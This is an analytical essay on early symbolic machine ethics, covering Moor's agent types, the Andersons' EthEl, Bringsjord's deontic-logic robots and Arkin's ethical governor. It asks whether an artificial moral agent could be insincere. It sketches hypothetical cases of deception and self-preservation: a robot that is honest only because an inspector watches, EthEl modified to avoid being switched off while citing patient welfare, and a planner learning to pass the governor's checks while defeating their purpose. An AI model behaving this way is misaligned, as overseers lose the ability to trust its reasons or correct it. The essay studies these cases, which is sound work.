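# Why symbolic machine ethics left no conceptual room for an insincere artificial moral agent

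## What it would mean for an artificial moral agent to be insincere

Machine ethics is a research field that tries to build machines able to make acceptable moral decisions. It concerns the conduct of the machines themselves, whereas the older field of computer ethics dealt with how people use computers, including hacking, privacy and software ownership. Philosophers and computer scientists had been writing since about 2000 about "artificial moral agents", meaning programs or robots that make moral decisions and act on them. The field took an organised form in autumn 2005, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on it, listing Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen as co-chairs. According to the author note in Anderson and Anderson's *Robot Be Good*, this was the first international symposium on the subject.

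In the abstract that AAAI published, the organisers wrote that the time had come "for adding an ethical dimension to at least some machines". They hoped the work would expose faults in existing ethical theories and ease public worry, and they suggested that the idea of autonomous machines without ethics might be at the root of all fear of machine intelligence. The abstract does not mention the possibility of a machine whose ethical dimension is only a pretence.

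The AAAI (2005) proceedings include a paper on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and another on a mobile robot that would follow utilitarianism. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard found that every paper on implementation relied on logic except one by Marcello Guarini, who trained a neural network. Hibbard had a grievance because the organisers had rejected his own paper, but anyone can check his count against the proceedings. Early machine ethics was therefore mostly symbolic. Researchers wrote moral knowledge as explicit rules, logic or plans over statements that people can read, and seldom had a program learn it as numerical weights. In 2006 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on the field, with articles by Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, and by James Moor, a philosopher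 at Dartmouth College whose classification of ethical machines became standard.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor gave the most accessible version of the classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner arrive at appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that hands out the right amount of money is an example.

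An explicit ethical agent identifies ethical information in many kinds of situation, applies general principles to it, and resolves conflicts between those principles reasonably. Moor thought a sophisticated machine of this kind was still "futuristic", so he used Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act, as his example. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, can do the same and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Moor advised the field to aim for explicit agents, because he considered full agency too ambitious for the time being and implicit agency not ambitious enough.

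Moor also described bad machines. His "Goodman agent" is a program with the millennium bug. It compares dates correctly until 2000 and wrongly afterwards, and so changes from an ethical impact agent into an unethical one. A spam zombie, a computer that a virus causes to send junk mail, is an implicit unethical agent with a "built in vice". Moor names no bad counterpart to the explicit agent, either in 2009 or in the earlier version of the article, Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*. An insincere machine would have to be such a counterpart, because a machine needs a fairly good grasp of ethics to fake being ethical.

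The category of explicit ethical agents has no sharp boundary. In 2007 Moor allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and he described the explicit agent as one that has general principles "or at least" acts as if it had them. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) give a limiting case in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*. A machine watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar, and offers insulin at a fixed threshold. The inference is hard and the decision is important, but the ethical part is one unambiguous rule that somebody else wrote. They hold that the machine does ethical reasoning only to an insignificant degree. A machine that has to weigh a patient's health against the patient's right to refuse does much more of it.

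### Acting from duty and acting in accordance with duty

On Moor's account, explicit agents "can be thought of as acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics". The contrast comes from Immanuel Kant, who wrote in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a morally good action must conform to the moral law and also be done for the sake of that law. Otherwise the conformity is "contingent and precarious", because a motive unrelated to morality will produce lawful actions now and then, but unlawful ones more often.

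Velleman's *Reading Kant's Groundwork* compares two versions of Kant's shopkeeper. Both give correct change, so a customer counting coins could not tell them apart. One does so because he wants to attract more customers. The other would rather shortchange people and refrains solely because it is forbidden. The first acts in accordance with duty but from inclination; the second acts from duty, and only his action has what Kant calls moral worth.

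Velleman explains that when an agent is inclined toward something, here easy gain, the agent then considers whether any valid principle makes that inclination a good enough reason to act. In Kant's image, the will stands at a crossroads between principle and incentive, and one of the two has to determine what it does. The distinction between the shopkeepers therefore presupposes an agent that could act from more than one motive.

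When Moor applies the distinction to machines, he appears to base it on representation instead. He does not explicitly say that a machine acts from ethics because it represents ethics, but his summary gives no other basis. The implicit agent has automatic reactions, while the explicit agent has principles that it interprets to fit the case. (Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson use Kant in much the same way to defend explicit principles.) But the shopkeeper who is honest for the sake of trade must also represent honesty, or he could not practise it so reliably. Representation therefore distinguishes both shopkeepers from the cash machine, but not from each other.

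Moor has a partial answer in the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. On this view, Moor writes, explicit agents act on their beliefs in ethical principles, their understanding of the facts, and "their desire to perform the right action". That desire corresponds to Kant's motive, which Moor simply assumes the agents have. If a robot instead desired to keep its owner's confidence, its behaviour might look the same for years.

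### Three conditions for insincerity

An artificial moral agent is insincere when all of the following hold:

1. Its governing aim differs from its professed principle. The governing aim is whatever in fact selects its actions; the professed principle is the moral principle it cites, or appears by its conduct to follow.
2. It represents a judge, meaning any person or process that assesses it and can reward, correct or stop it.
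3. It chooses moral conduct or moral talk for its effect on that judge.

The conditions do not require consciousness. Danaher points out in *Robot Betrayal* that giving a robot a goal state is not philosophically suspect, since even the simplest algorithm has an output that it "aims" to produce. A program can represent a judge just as simply, if something in it stands for the assessor and predictions about the assessor's reaction feed into the choice of action.

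Suppose a robot at a shop till runs a program that maximises takings and contains a model of an inspector who can withdraw the shop's licence. The robot gives correct change because it predicts that the inspector would catch it giving wrong change, but when a customer asks why, it cites fairness. This robot is insincere. If its screen announced that it gives correct change to protect the licence, the first condition would fail, and the robot would be prudent and open about it. If the program had no model of the inspector and gave correct change only because miscounting slows the queue, the robot's honesty would be as precarious as Kant feared, but it would not be aimed at anyone. If a fixed rule made the robot give correct change whatever the inspector did, the third condition would fail because the model of the inspector would have no effect on the robot's behaviour.

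One could test the robot by altering only its estimate of whether the inspector is watching, then checking whether it gives too little change. If it does, that would be strong evidence of insincerity. Correct change would prove little, since a robot that always expects an inspector will always give the right amount. To settle the question, someone has to examine how the program selects its actions, which is feasible when people can read its rules.

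Danaher's definition of robotic deception is close to these conditions but wider. For him, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people attach to it, and this serves an ulterior end of the robot or a third party. The definition covers a robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording for the manufacturer. Danaher wants people to ask whose motives the signals serve, and in this case they are the manufacturer's. The robot needs no model of a judge and no aim of its own to hide, so the insincerity, if that is the right word, is the company's. For cases where the end is the robot's own, Danaher cites Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once it is strong enough.

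Several other failings can look like insincerity from outside.

| Failing | Example | Why it is not insincerity |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A robot that aims to protect people fails to detect someone in the room. | It acts on the principle it professes, with a false belief about the facts. |
| Malfunction | The Goodman agent misorders dates after 2000. | A fault produced the behaviour, and no judge figures in it. |
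| Weakness of will | A man who believes he ought to visit a sick friend stays on the sofa. | He means what he professes and fails to live up to it. |
| Open wrongdoing | A spam zombie sends junk mail. | It professes no moral principle. |

Cave and colleagues distinguish the ability to reason about ethics from ethically acceptable behavior, and they stress that the first does not guarantee the second, so a machine capable of moral reasoning can still err. An insincere machine is hard to place in this scheme because it can have both properties, at least while the judge is watching. Cave and colleagues come closest to the problem when they ask that a machine's explanations reflect, at least to some degree, the reasoning that actually produced its decisions.

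### The argument that the question cannot arise

An "ethics module" is the part of a program that ranks, permits or forbids actions on moral grounds. The argument that nobody could sensibly ask whether a symbolic moral agent was sincere uses this definition and the earlier ones.

1. In a symbolic artificial moral agent, the ethics module alone selects actions.
2. The ethics module selects them by the same principle that the agent professes.
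3. Insincerity needs some other motive, one that selects moral conduct for its effect on a judge.
4. So a symbolic artificial moral agent has no motive from which it could be insincere.
5. A question about sincerity has a point only where insincerity is possible.
6. So the question whether such an agent is sincere cannot arise.

The argument needs premises 2 and 5, though short versions tend to omit them. Without premise 2, a module could rank actions by one principle while the agent's explanations cited another. Without premise 5, the argument shows only that the agent is always sincere, which is a weaker conclusion and gives the agent credit for candour that we would not give a cash machine.

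Moor's discussion of free will gives the argument some support. On a common view, people need freedom because they have to overcome temptation and self-interest. Moor asks why robots could not be built to resist both, and so be "more like angels than we are". But a robot that resists a temptation still has one, and only a robot without temptations clearly satisfies premise 1.

Premise 1 is also the most likely to be false, because it is a factual claim about how each program works. A robot usually has a job as well as an ethics, and if a separate part of the program chooses actions for the job, the ethics module no longer selects alone. Hibbard argued in his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that a truly intelligent machine must learn a model of the world from experience, and that this model is liable to override any ethics its makers wrote directly in logic.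 If he was right, premise 1 holds only for machines too limited to learn much. Such an override would not by itself make a machine insincere, since the learned model might override the rules without taking a judge into account.

### Three readings of "no room"

The claim that symbolic machine ethics left no room for insincerity may be about the programs people built, the concepts they worked with, or what symbolic methods can represent. Different evidence bears on each of these claims.

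If the claim is about programs, it means that no system of the period met the three conditions. Testing it requires examining designs and code to see what chose the action, whether any part of the program represented an overseer, and whether predictions about that overseer affected the choice. One program that met all three conditions would refute the claim, and programs that met one or two would show how much was missing. A search that found no program that met all three would support the claim only for the systems examined.

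If the claim is about concepts, the evidence is in the definitions and tests machine ethicists proposed and the dangers they discussed. Moor's list of bad machines doesn't include an insincere one, which supports the claim. He also proposed evaluating robots by comparing their decisions with those of humans, or by asking for justifications and judging how persuasive they are. This supports the claim too, because a fluent hypocrite would do well on both tests, although Moor offered them as tests of competence. His account of explicit agents counts against the claim because it includes a desire, and changing what the agent desires would make it insincere. A machine ethicist's discussion of a robot that behaves well for its own advantage would be stronger counter-evidence, if it dated from the period. Cave and colleagues warned that malicious machines might produce deceptive moral explanations,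 but their warning comes too late to count, and they trace the danger to bad designers, hackers and coding errors. The evidence also depends on who belonged to the field, which is unclear in cases like Hibbard's, who wrote about the ethics of intelligent machines in 2005 and was offered a poster at the symposium.

The most ambitious claim, about symbolic methods, is that no program made of readable rules could be insincere, whoever wrote it and for whatever purpose. Establishing this would take an argument that some part of insincerity, perhaps modeling a judge or choosing conduct for its effect on that judge, cannot be expressed in rules. Examples of sincere programs would not be enough, however many there were. A single symbolic program that met the three conditions would refute the claim, even if it came from outside machine ethics and its author had no interest in morality.

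## EthEl and the hospital robots, where the ethical rule chooses the action

EthEl is a program that reminds elderly patients to take their medication and decides whether to report a refusal. It is a good first test of the claim about programs because a short moral rule that anyone can read settles those decisions. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, took the rule from MedEthEx, an earlier program of theirs that gives ethical advice to health-care workers.

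### How the Andersons obtained the rule

The Andersons started from prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that we should try to fulfil but that a stronger duty can override, as when someone breaks a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons object that people who rely on intuition will tend to favour whichever duty lets them rationalise their self-interest. Such a person cites a duty but acts from self-interest, which is close to insincerity. So the Andersons recognised the problem in humans, and an objective decision procedure would leave less room for it.

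*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) uses a common medical dilemma that is small enough to write out in full. A competent adult refuses a treatment, and the health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: nonmaleficence (avoiding or preventing harm), beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare) and respect for autonomy (letting patients decide about their own bodies). A refusal counts as fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free from outside pressure and from internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

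Each action gets a score on each duty, from +2 for strong satisfaction to −2 for a serious violation. A nonmaleficence score of +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented. Beneficence scores work the same way for improvements in the patient's quality of life. Autonomy has only three possible scores: −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that seems less than fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting a fully autonomous refusal. Nobody in this dilemma may force treatment on the patient, so −2 never arises. Three levels of possible harm, three levels of possible benefit and two grades of autonomy give 18 cases.

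The program compares actions using a relation called "supersedes", where action A supersedes action B if A is ethically preferable to B. To test this, the program subtracts B's score from A's for each of the three duties and checks the differences against a set of conditions.

The Andersons and Armen got those conditions from inductive logic programming, a machine-learning method that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. They gave it four of the 18 cases, along with the right answers. Each difference in the table is the right action's score minus the wrong action's.

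| Training case | Right answer | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing religious beliefs lead a patient to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| False rumours lead a patient to refuse a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus. | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| A patient with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is healthy and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
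| A patient refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, and the doctor believes that depression is the reason. | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The algorithm also received the same four cases with the actions swapped, as examples of wrong answers. It began with the most general hypothesis, that every action supersedes every other. It then added and tightened clauses until they covered all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Anderson and colleagues print the four resulting clauses as inequalities without names, so the names below are only labels.

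| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | any | any | at least 3 |
| Low stakes | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| Harm | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| Lost benefit | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

One action supersedes another if the differences meet every condition in at least one row. This means a health-care worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence at all or severely violate beneficence. The Andersons believe nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in what ethicists already thought.

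The rule gave the right answer in the other 14 cases. In one, a patient refuses, for religious reasons, an antibiotic that would prevent mild complications. Accepting the refusal scores −1 on nonmaleficence, −1 on beneficence and +2 on autonomy, while trying again to change the patient's mind scores +1, +1 and −1. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives −2, −2 and +3, so the full-autonomy clause applies and the doctor should accept the refusal.

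This success is less impressive than the ratio of 4 to 14 suggests, because full autonomy alone decides nine of the 18 cases and possible harm decides another six. The right answers came from a published discussion by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, so the result shows that the rule generalises their judgements but is not independent evidence that those judgements are correct.

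What the algorithm could learn matters more for the question of sincerity. A learner trained on ethicists' verdicts might learn what pleases ethicists, which is not quite the same as what is right. This one could not, because its only inputs were three differences, in harm, benefit and autonomy, so no clause it formed could mention an ethicist, a test or an overseer.

The team considered giving each duty a numerical weight but rejected linear weights as not expressive enough, as two of the training cases show. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Linear weights give the right answer in the life-saving antibiotic case only if 3*c* is greater than 4(*a* + *b*), and in the chemotherapy case only if *a* + *b* is greater than *c*. Together these conditions make 3*c* greater than 4*c*, which is impossible unless *c* is negative, and a negative weight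 would count respect for autonomy against an action. Under the learned rule, a fully autonomous refusal determines the action however much harm will follow.

The program is therefore only loosely "hand-coded". People chose the duties, the scale, the cases and the answers, and an algorithm wrote the clauses. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson explain that the learning happens while they design the software, and that they then encode the finished principle in the robot. They planned for later programs to discover the duties too, adding one when ethicists gave different verdicts on two cases with identical scores. The learned principle is still symbolic in the sense that matters here, because four lines of inequalities contain everything the algorithm learned.

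### From advice to action

MedEthEx only advises. It asks the user questions about the patient, turns the answers into duty scores, applies the clauses and displays the preferable action with a justification. The health-care worker then decides whether to follow the advice. Anderson and colleagues thought that the public would accept an adviser more easily than a machine that acted on its own, and that an adviser could hand a case back to a person when experts disagreed about it.

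EthEl uses the same clauses and acts on the result. Notifying the overseer, usually a physician, replaces trying again, and not notifying replaces accepting the refusal. The Andersons put the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could find a patient, bring the medication, talk to the patient and e-mail the overseer. *Robot Be Good* describes it as, to their knowledge, the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

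The overseer enters five things: when the patient should take the medication, how much harm missing it could do, how long that harm would take to develop, how much good the medication could do, and how long it would take to lose that good. The robot uses these to calculate how the duty scores change over time. It reminds the patient or notifies the overseer once that action supersedes not taking it.

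### A refused dose, hour by hour

Suppose a patient refuses a dose at 10:00. The figures here are invented, but the scale and the clauses are the Andersons'. The physician has entered that, without the dose, the patient will lose a modest benefit (level 1) after two hours and suffer considerable harm (level 2) after eight. If the levels rise in whole steps, the harm reaches level 1 after four hours.

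Notifying the physician scores −1 on autonomy because it challenges the patient's decision. Not notifying scores +1, assuming the refusal is less than fully autonomous. The table gives the scores for notifying minus the scores for not notifying.

| Time | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Wait |
| 12:00 | 0 | +2 | −2 | Wait |
| 14:00 | +2 | +2 | −2 | Notify |

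At 10:00 only the patient's autonomy is at stake, and no clause supports notifying. By noon the patient has lost the benefit of the dose, but the lost-benefit clause requires a difference of at least 3 and the difference is only 2, so EthEl still waits. (With the signs reversed, the low-stakes clause supports waiting at both times.) By 14:00 notifying scores +1 on nonmaleficence, because it would prevent some harm, and not notifying scores −1. The difference of 2 satisfies the harm clause, so EthEl e-mails the physician. A later paper by Anderson gives a similar score in an example where failing to notify an overseer about refused medication might involve one degree of harm.

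The assumption about autonomy has a large effect, because if the refusal were fully autonomous, not notifying would score +2, the autonomy difference would be −3, and no clause would favour notifying, however severe the harm. The overseer's five inputs do not include the patient's reasons, so a robot that runs on these clauses has to rely on an assumption about those reasons. *Robot Be Good* states the robot's principle without the condition that the refusal be less than fully autonomous. The Andersons may have fixed the autonomy score in advance, which would make the shorter statement accurate for EthEl. Otherwise the English version would misdescribe the clauses, but that would be a translation error rather than insincerity.

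### Where the justification comes from

If the physician asks why EthEl sent the e-mail, the calculation already contains the answer. The harm clause applied because notifying would prevent some harm and the refusal was not fully autonomous. A program can print this explanation by naming the clause and filling in the scores.

EthEl uses the supersedes relation to choose whether to remind and whether to notify, but not whether or how to justify itself. It doesn't estimate whether the physician will find an explanation convincing, so it would give the same answer to a friendly nurse and to an inspector considering withdrawing it from the ward.

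The Andersons did care about the audience for these explanations, and argued in 2007 that a machine would not satisfy its doubters unless it could justify its actions by acceptable principles. But that was their reason for designing the machine this way, and the machine itself does not use it. Their later work keeps the same arrangement. On the project's website, Machine Ethics, the last stage of the method is to install a principle in a system so that it can "determine and defend" preferable actions. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) likewise use principles both to guide an eldercare robot and to justify its actions.

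The argument in the previous section needed the premise that an artificial moral agent acts on the principle it professes. In EthEl's case the premise is true because of how the Andersons connected the parts. They could have attached a separate text generator that cited the patient's welfare whichever clause had applied, and the clauses would have been just as readable. Readable rules let an inspector discover a mismatch of this kind, but they do not prevent one. (Trained language models can produce explanations that do not reflect how they reached an answer, and there the inspector has no clauses to check.)

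### How machine ethicists meant to test good conduct

An inspector can settle these questions for EthEl by reading its program, but machine ethicists mostly proposed testing their machines from the outside.

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a "comparative moral Turing test" in 2000. Alan Turing had suggested judging a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its conversation from a human's. In the moral version, an evaluator reads pairs of descriptions, one of what a person did in a moral dilemma and one of what a machine did, and picks the less moral action in each pair. The machine passes if the evaluator does not pick its actions significantly more often than the human's.

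The test has practical advantages. The evaluator does not need a definition of ethical behaviour, and a machine that acts well but cannot explain itself has a fair chance. But the test assumes that the description of an action contains everything the evaluator needs. This leaves out motive, so Kant's two shopkeepers would receive the same mark. Allen and his co-authors pointed out a different weakness. People often behave badly, so a machine could pass and still fall well short of what we would want from it.

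The Andersons' variant replaced the ordinary human with a trained ethicist. They also wanted the ethicist and the machine to disclose the principles behind their decisions, so that someone could compare those too. In 2007 they were still planning this test, and their evidence was that the rule had succeeded on the remaining cases and agreed with Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help. Comparing principles gets closer to motive than comparing actions does, but it assumes that the principle a machine cites is the one that determined its action. This is true of EthEl, though it might not be true of a machine that composed its justifications separately, and the test could not distinguish between the two.

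Moor proposed testing a robot by comparing verdicts or by asking for justifications, and he preferred the second because people often disagree about the right verdict. A robot passes if its justifications are as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. This assumes that persuasiveness is a sign of competence, which is true for a machine like EthEl because it cannot adjust its reasons to the listener. But a machine with a model of its examiner might be persuasive only because that model is good, and it could outscore an honest machine.

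Moor also thought that the intentional stance was the best way to appreciate a robot's overall ethical competence, because sophisticated programs are too complicated to follow in detail, although he allowed that evidence from its design and hardware was important. But EthEl's four clauses are simple enough to follow, so in this case the program is a better guide than the intentional stance. An observer who knew only the robot's conduct could credit it with a desire to help the patient or a desire to impress the physician. Someone who had read the clauses would have no reason to credit it with the second desire, because nothing in the program corresponds to it.

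### A machine that might go bad

In 2007 the Andersons raised the possibility that a machine might start out behaving ethically and later decide to behave unethically for its own advantage. They suspected that this fear came from experience with people, who learn moral principles but still favour themselves.

They replied with an argument from a 2006 lecture by the philosopher Eric Dietrich. Dietrich argued that humans evolved in competition with others and may have inherited a tendency towards unethical behaviour because it helped them to survive. Engineers can build machines without that tendency. If the machines also had our good qualities and followed principles from the exceptional people who think hardest about ethics, they could be better than we are. The Andersons conceded that this might not completely satisfy people who worried about living alongside intelligent machines. They added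 that society might be unable to stop the research, in which case it would be important to have ethical principles ready to put into the machines.

Dietrich's argument works well enough for EthEl, which has no competitive drives because nobody gave it any. It is weak as a general reassurance, because aims unrelated to morality can come from sources other than evolution. The shop robot in the previous section did not evolve, but a programmer designed it to maximise takings, and that aim is enough to make a reputation for honesty useful to it.

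The machine in the Andersons' scenario is ethical first and unethical afterwards. Its good conduct in the first period is genuine, so an observer is right to trust it then. A machine that was pretending would have the same self-interested aim from the beginning, and would behave well because good behaviour served that aim for the moment. Trusting it would be a mistake from the first day, even if it had not yet done anything wrong.

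These possibilities call for different precautions. People should keep watching a machine that might become corrupted, since a change of motive will sooner or later affect its conduct. But if the machine is pretending, it may be behaving well only because it is watched, so more watching will not reveal its motive.

The Andersons imagined a machine that sought its own advantage, and they complained about people who cite a duty while serving themselves. They did not combine these ideas and ask about a machine that cited its duties for its own advantage. This supports a narrower version of the claim that symbolic machine ethics left no conceptual room for an insincere agent, since the Andersons had most of the ideas they needed to describe pretence.

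### Proof as a reason for trust

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed that a robot should be able to prove that its actions are ethically allowed. They wanted more assurance than observed good behaviour could give, and considered mechanical proof perhaps the most effective tool for establishing trust.

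The proofs use deontic logic, which extends ordinary logic with ways of stating that something is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. If O(*p*) means that *p* is obligatory, then *p* is forbidden when O(not-*p*) holds and permissible when it does not. For example, if a hospital's code makes it obligatory not to switch off a patient's life support, then switching it off is forbidden, and a program can derive this without understanding anything about life or death.

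Simple versions of deontic logic describe what ought to be the case but not who ought to bring it about. For example, "The patient ought to be free of pain" does not oblige either of two robots on a ward to fetch the painkiller. The logician John Horty had developed a version in which obligations belong to particular agents, and Bringsjord and his colleagues built on it.

Bringsjord and his colleagues imagine a hospital where two robots each care for one patient. One patient is on life support, and the other needs a very expensive drug to control severe pain. A harsh enough utilitarian code might require the robots to end the life support or delay the drug to save resources, or even to disconnect a patient so that surgeons could use the organs to save other people. Bringsjord's group wants the robots to follow whatever code their human overseers have chosen, and to take only actions they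 can show to be permissible under it. If a robot cannot reach a verdict, it has to stop and consult the overseers.

The proposal does not favour any particular ethical theory. It aims to establish that the robots perform only permissible actions and every obligatory one, apart from complications when actions tie or conflict. To show that the approach was feasible, the researchers encoded a deontic logic in Athena, a computer system for constructing and checking proofs, but no robots worked on a ward. In their 2007 survey of the field, the Andersons noted doubts about whether such logics were efficient and relevant to practice.

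A proof of this kind shows that an ethical code allows or requires an action if the description of the situation is accurate. This is especially useful in a hospital, where a robot might face combinations of circumstances that nobody had thought to test. But the proof does not rule out a bad code, as the organ example shows, or a sensor that wrongly reported that the patient was stable. It also does not rule out that the software on the robot differs from the software the proof describes, for example because a technician has installed a patch that acts before the prover has finished.

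The proof also doesn't show why the robot proposed the action, and this gap is the one most relevant to sincerity. If the code makes an action obligatory, it in effect determines what the robot does, but if it merely permits several actions, something else has to determine which one the robot takes. Suppose a robot may visit its patients in any order, and always begins with those whose relatives fill in the hospital's feedback forms. The robot can prove that each visit is permissible, and every proof would still be valid if it told the relatives that it went where the need was greatest.

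### Applying the three conditions

Of the three conditions for insincerity, EthEl clearly fails the one about aims. The same clauses choose its actions and supply its reasons, so its governing aim is the principle it professes.

The Andersons treated a robot's practical needs as duties, so those needs did not bring in a second aim. In *Robot Be Good* they imagine a day in the life of a more capable EthEl. In the morning, once the robot's battery is fully charged, the duty to do good overrides the duty to maintain itself, and it starts to visit residents. Later, while the residents are absorbed in a television show, the battery runs low and no other duty is pending, so the duty to itself takes priority and the robot returns to its charger. Even when EthEl looks after itself, it acts on the same principle it would cite if asked.

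Slides by Anderson and Anderson (2017) describe a later design in which the robot can charge, remind, engage the patient, warn, notify or look for a task. Each action has a score for each of seven duties. At the moment shown, the principle selects reminding, which scores +1 for honouring commitments and −1 for maintaining readiness. Charging scores −1 and +1 on the same two duties, and notifying scores −2 for respect for autonomy.

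The slides also list ten things the robot perceives, including a low battery, the time for a reminder, a refusal of medication, persistent immobility and an ignored warning. None of them is about whether anyone is watching or assessing the robot. The test in the previous section, which changed only the robot's estimate of whether an inspector was present, could not be run with these inputs because the robot would have no such estimate to change.

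The original EthEl comes a little closer to representing a judge. Its overseer is a real person who could presumably correct it or switch it off, and the program contains the overseer's instructions and some way to e-mail him or her. It is debatable whether this amounts to representing a judge, since the program treats the overseer as a source of information about the medication and someone to notify of a refusal. Either way, EthEl does not predict what the overseer will think of it, so it cannot meet the condition of choosing conduct for its effect on a judge.

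MedEthEx is simpler still. Its user can reject its advice, but its clauses do not account for this. If the scores are the same, a doctor who has ignored its advice ten times will get the same advice the next time.

The hospital robots are harder to judge because Bringsjord and his colleagues described their design in less detail. Human overseers have a larger role than in EthEl, since they choose the ethical code and resolve the cases the prover cannot settle. The robots consult the overseers to get an answer, and nothing in the proposal has the robots predict what the overseers would approve of. As described, then, the hospital robots are not insincere either, but the reason is weaker than in EthEl's case. EthEl's rule picks a single action, while the hospital robots are only required to act permissibly, and the proposal does not specify how they choose among the permissible actions.

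Engineers could try to close some of this gap by proving that the robot would make the same choice whether or not it believed an overseer was present, as long as the patients' circumstances were the same. Computer-security researchers prove similar properties to show that secret data doesn't affect a program's public output. A proof about the robot would need a formal description of everything that affects its choice, including the parts of the robot unrelated to ethics. It would also be more direct evidence about sincerity than any number of proofs that particular actions were permissible.

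Neither design contains a temptation for its ethical rule to overcome, which led the computer scientist Drew McDermott to doubt that machines of this kind make ethical decisions at all. A programmer could easily supply one by adding to EthEl an estimate of how likely the physician is to switch it off for failing to report a refusal, and by scoring being switched off as a violation of the duty to maintain readiness. EthEl might then send an e-mail to protect itself. If it still took its justification from the clause that applied, it would give self-protection as its reason, and so would be openly prudent. But if the programmer also made it cite the patient's welfare in these cases, it would meet all three conditions. Both changes would take only a few additional readable rules, so EthEl is sincere because of what the Andersons chose to score and report, not because the program is symbolic.

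## Arkin's governor and Winfield's robots, whose tasks lie outside the ethics layer

EthEl's ethical rule chose its actions. In the robots that Ronald Arkin and Alan Winfield designed, the proposed actions come from a separate task, either a military mission or reaching a destination across a laboratory floor. An ethics layer then blocks a proposed action or ranks it against alternatives. The argument's first premise, that the ethics module alone selects actions, is therefore false of these machines. Because they have a second aim, we need to ask whether that aim could ever make it useful to behave well just for show.

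### A proposed strike on a funeral

Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed an "ethical governor" for armed robots with funding from the US Army Research Office. The name comes from the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the governor as largely a "bolt-on component" between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out.

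The governor reviews only lethal actions, using prohibitions and obligations as constraints. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when it may fire, while the obligations come only from the rules of engagement. People can read every constraint because each has a plain description and a note of its origin beside its logical formula. For example, the ban on attacking cultural property applies when the robot has identified a target and that target is near a cultural landmark.

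A strike has to pass four checks:

1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. No prohibition applies.
3. At least one obligation requires lethal force.
4. Some combination of weapon, aim and firing position would do the job without disproportionate harm to civilians.

The robot holds its fire if any check fails. Under the third check, it may shoot only when its orders require it to, so permission is not enough.

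Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in a simulator, on a scenario loosely based on a 2006 news report that the American military had declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. A drone flying a set route has authority to attack groups of enemy soldiers inside a "kill zone", and it finds such a group in a cemetery there. By default, the behavioural controller attacks any enemy it has identified, so it issues a command to fire. The governor converts the sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, including one that the target is near a cultural landmark, and compares them with the constraints. The cemetery counts as a landmark, so the second check fails and a suppression signal stops the weapon from firing. The governor also sends the violated constraint to the planning system, so that the human commander can learn why the weapon did not fire.

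Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, distinguish conceiving of an action, desiring it (having it as the preferred solution) and performing it. A governor could intervene at any of these stages, and Arkin's intervenes at the last. In their terms, the drone still desires the strike when the governor blocks it.

The drone also has a judge in the sense used here, because the governor assesses its proposals and can stop them. But the controller contains no model of the governor. It proposes the strike because of what the sensors detect, and it would propose the same strike if the governor were removed. It cannot offer a mild plan to get through review, or save a harsh one until review is weak. So the mission is a separate motive, but it cannot lead the robot to behave well just to satisfy the governor.

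This could change if the planning system learned from the governor's reports, which tell it which constraints a plan violated so that it can make a new one. The planner would then build up a crude model of the governor. Much of that learning would be harmless, as when a driver learns where the speed limits are. It would become suspect if the planner used what it had learned to find strikes that passed every check while doing what the constraints were meant to prevent.

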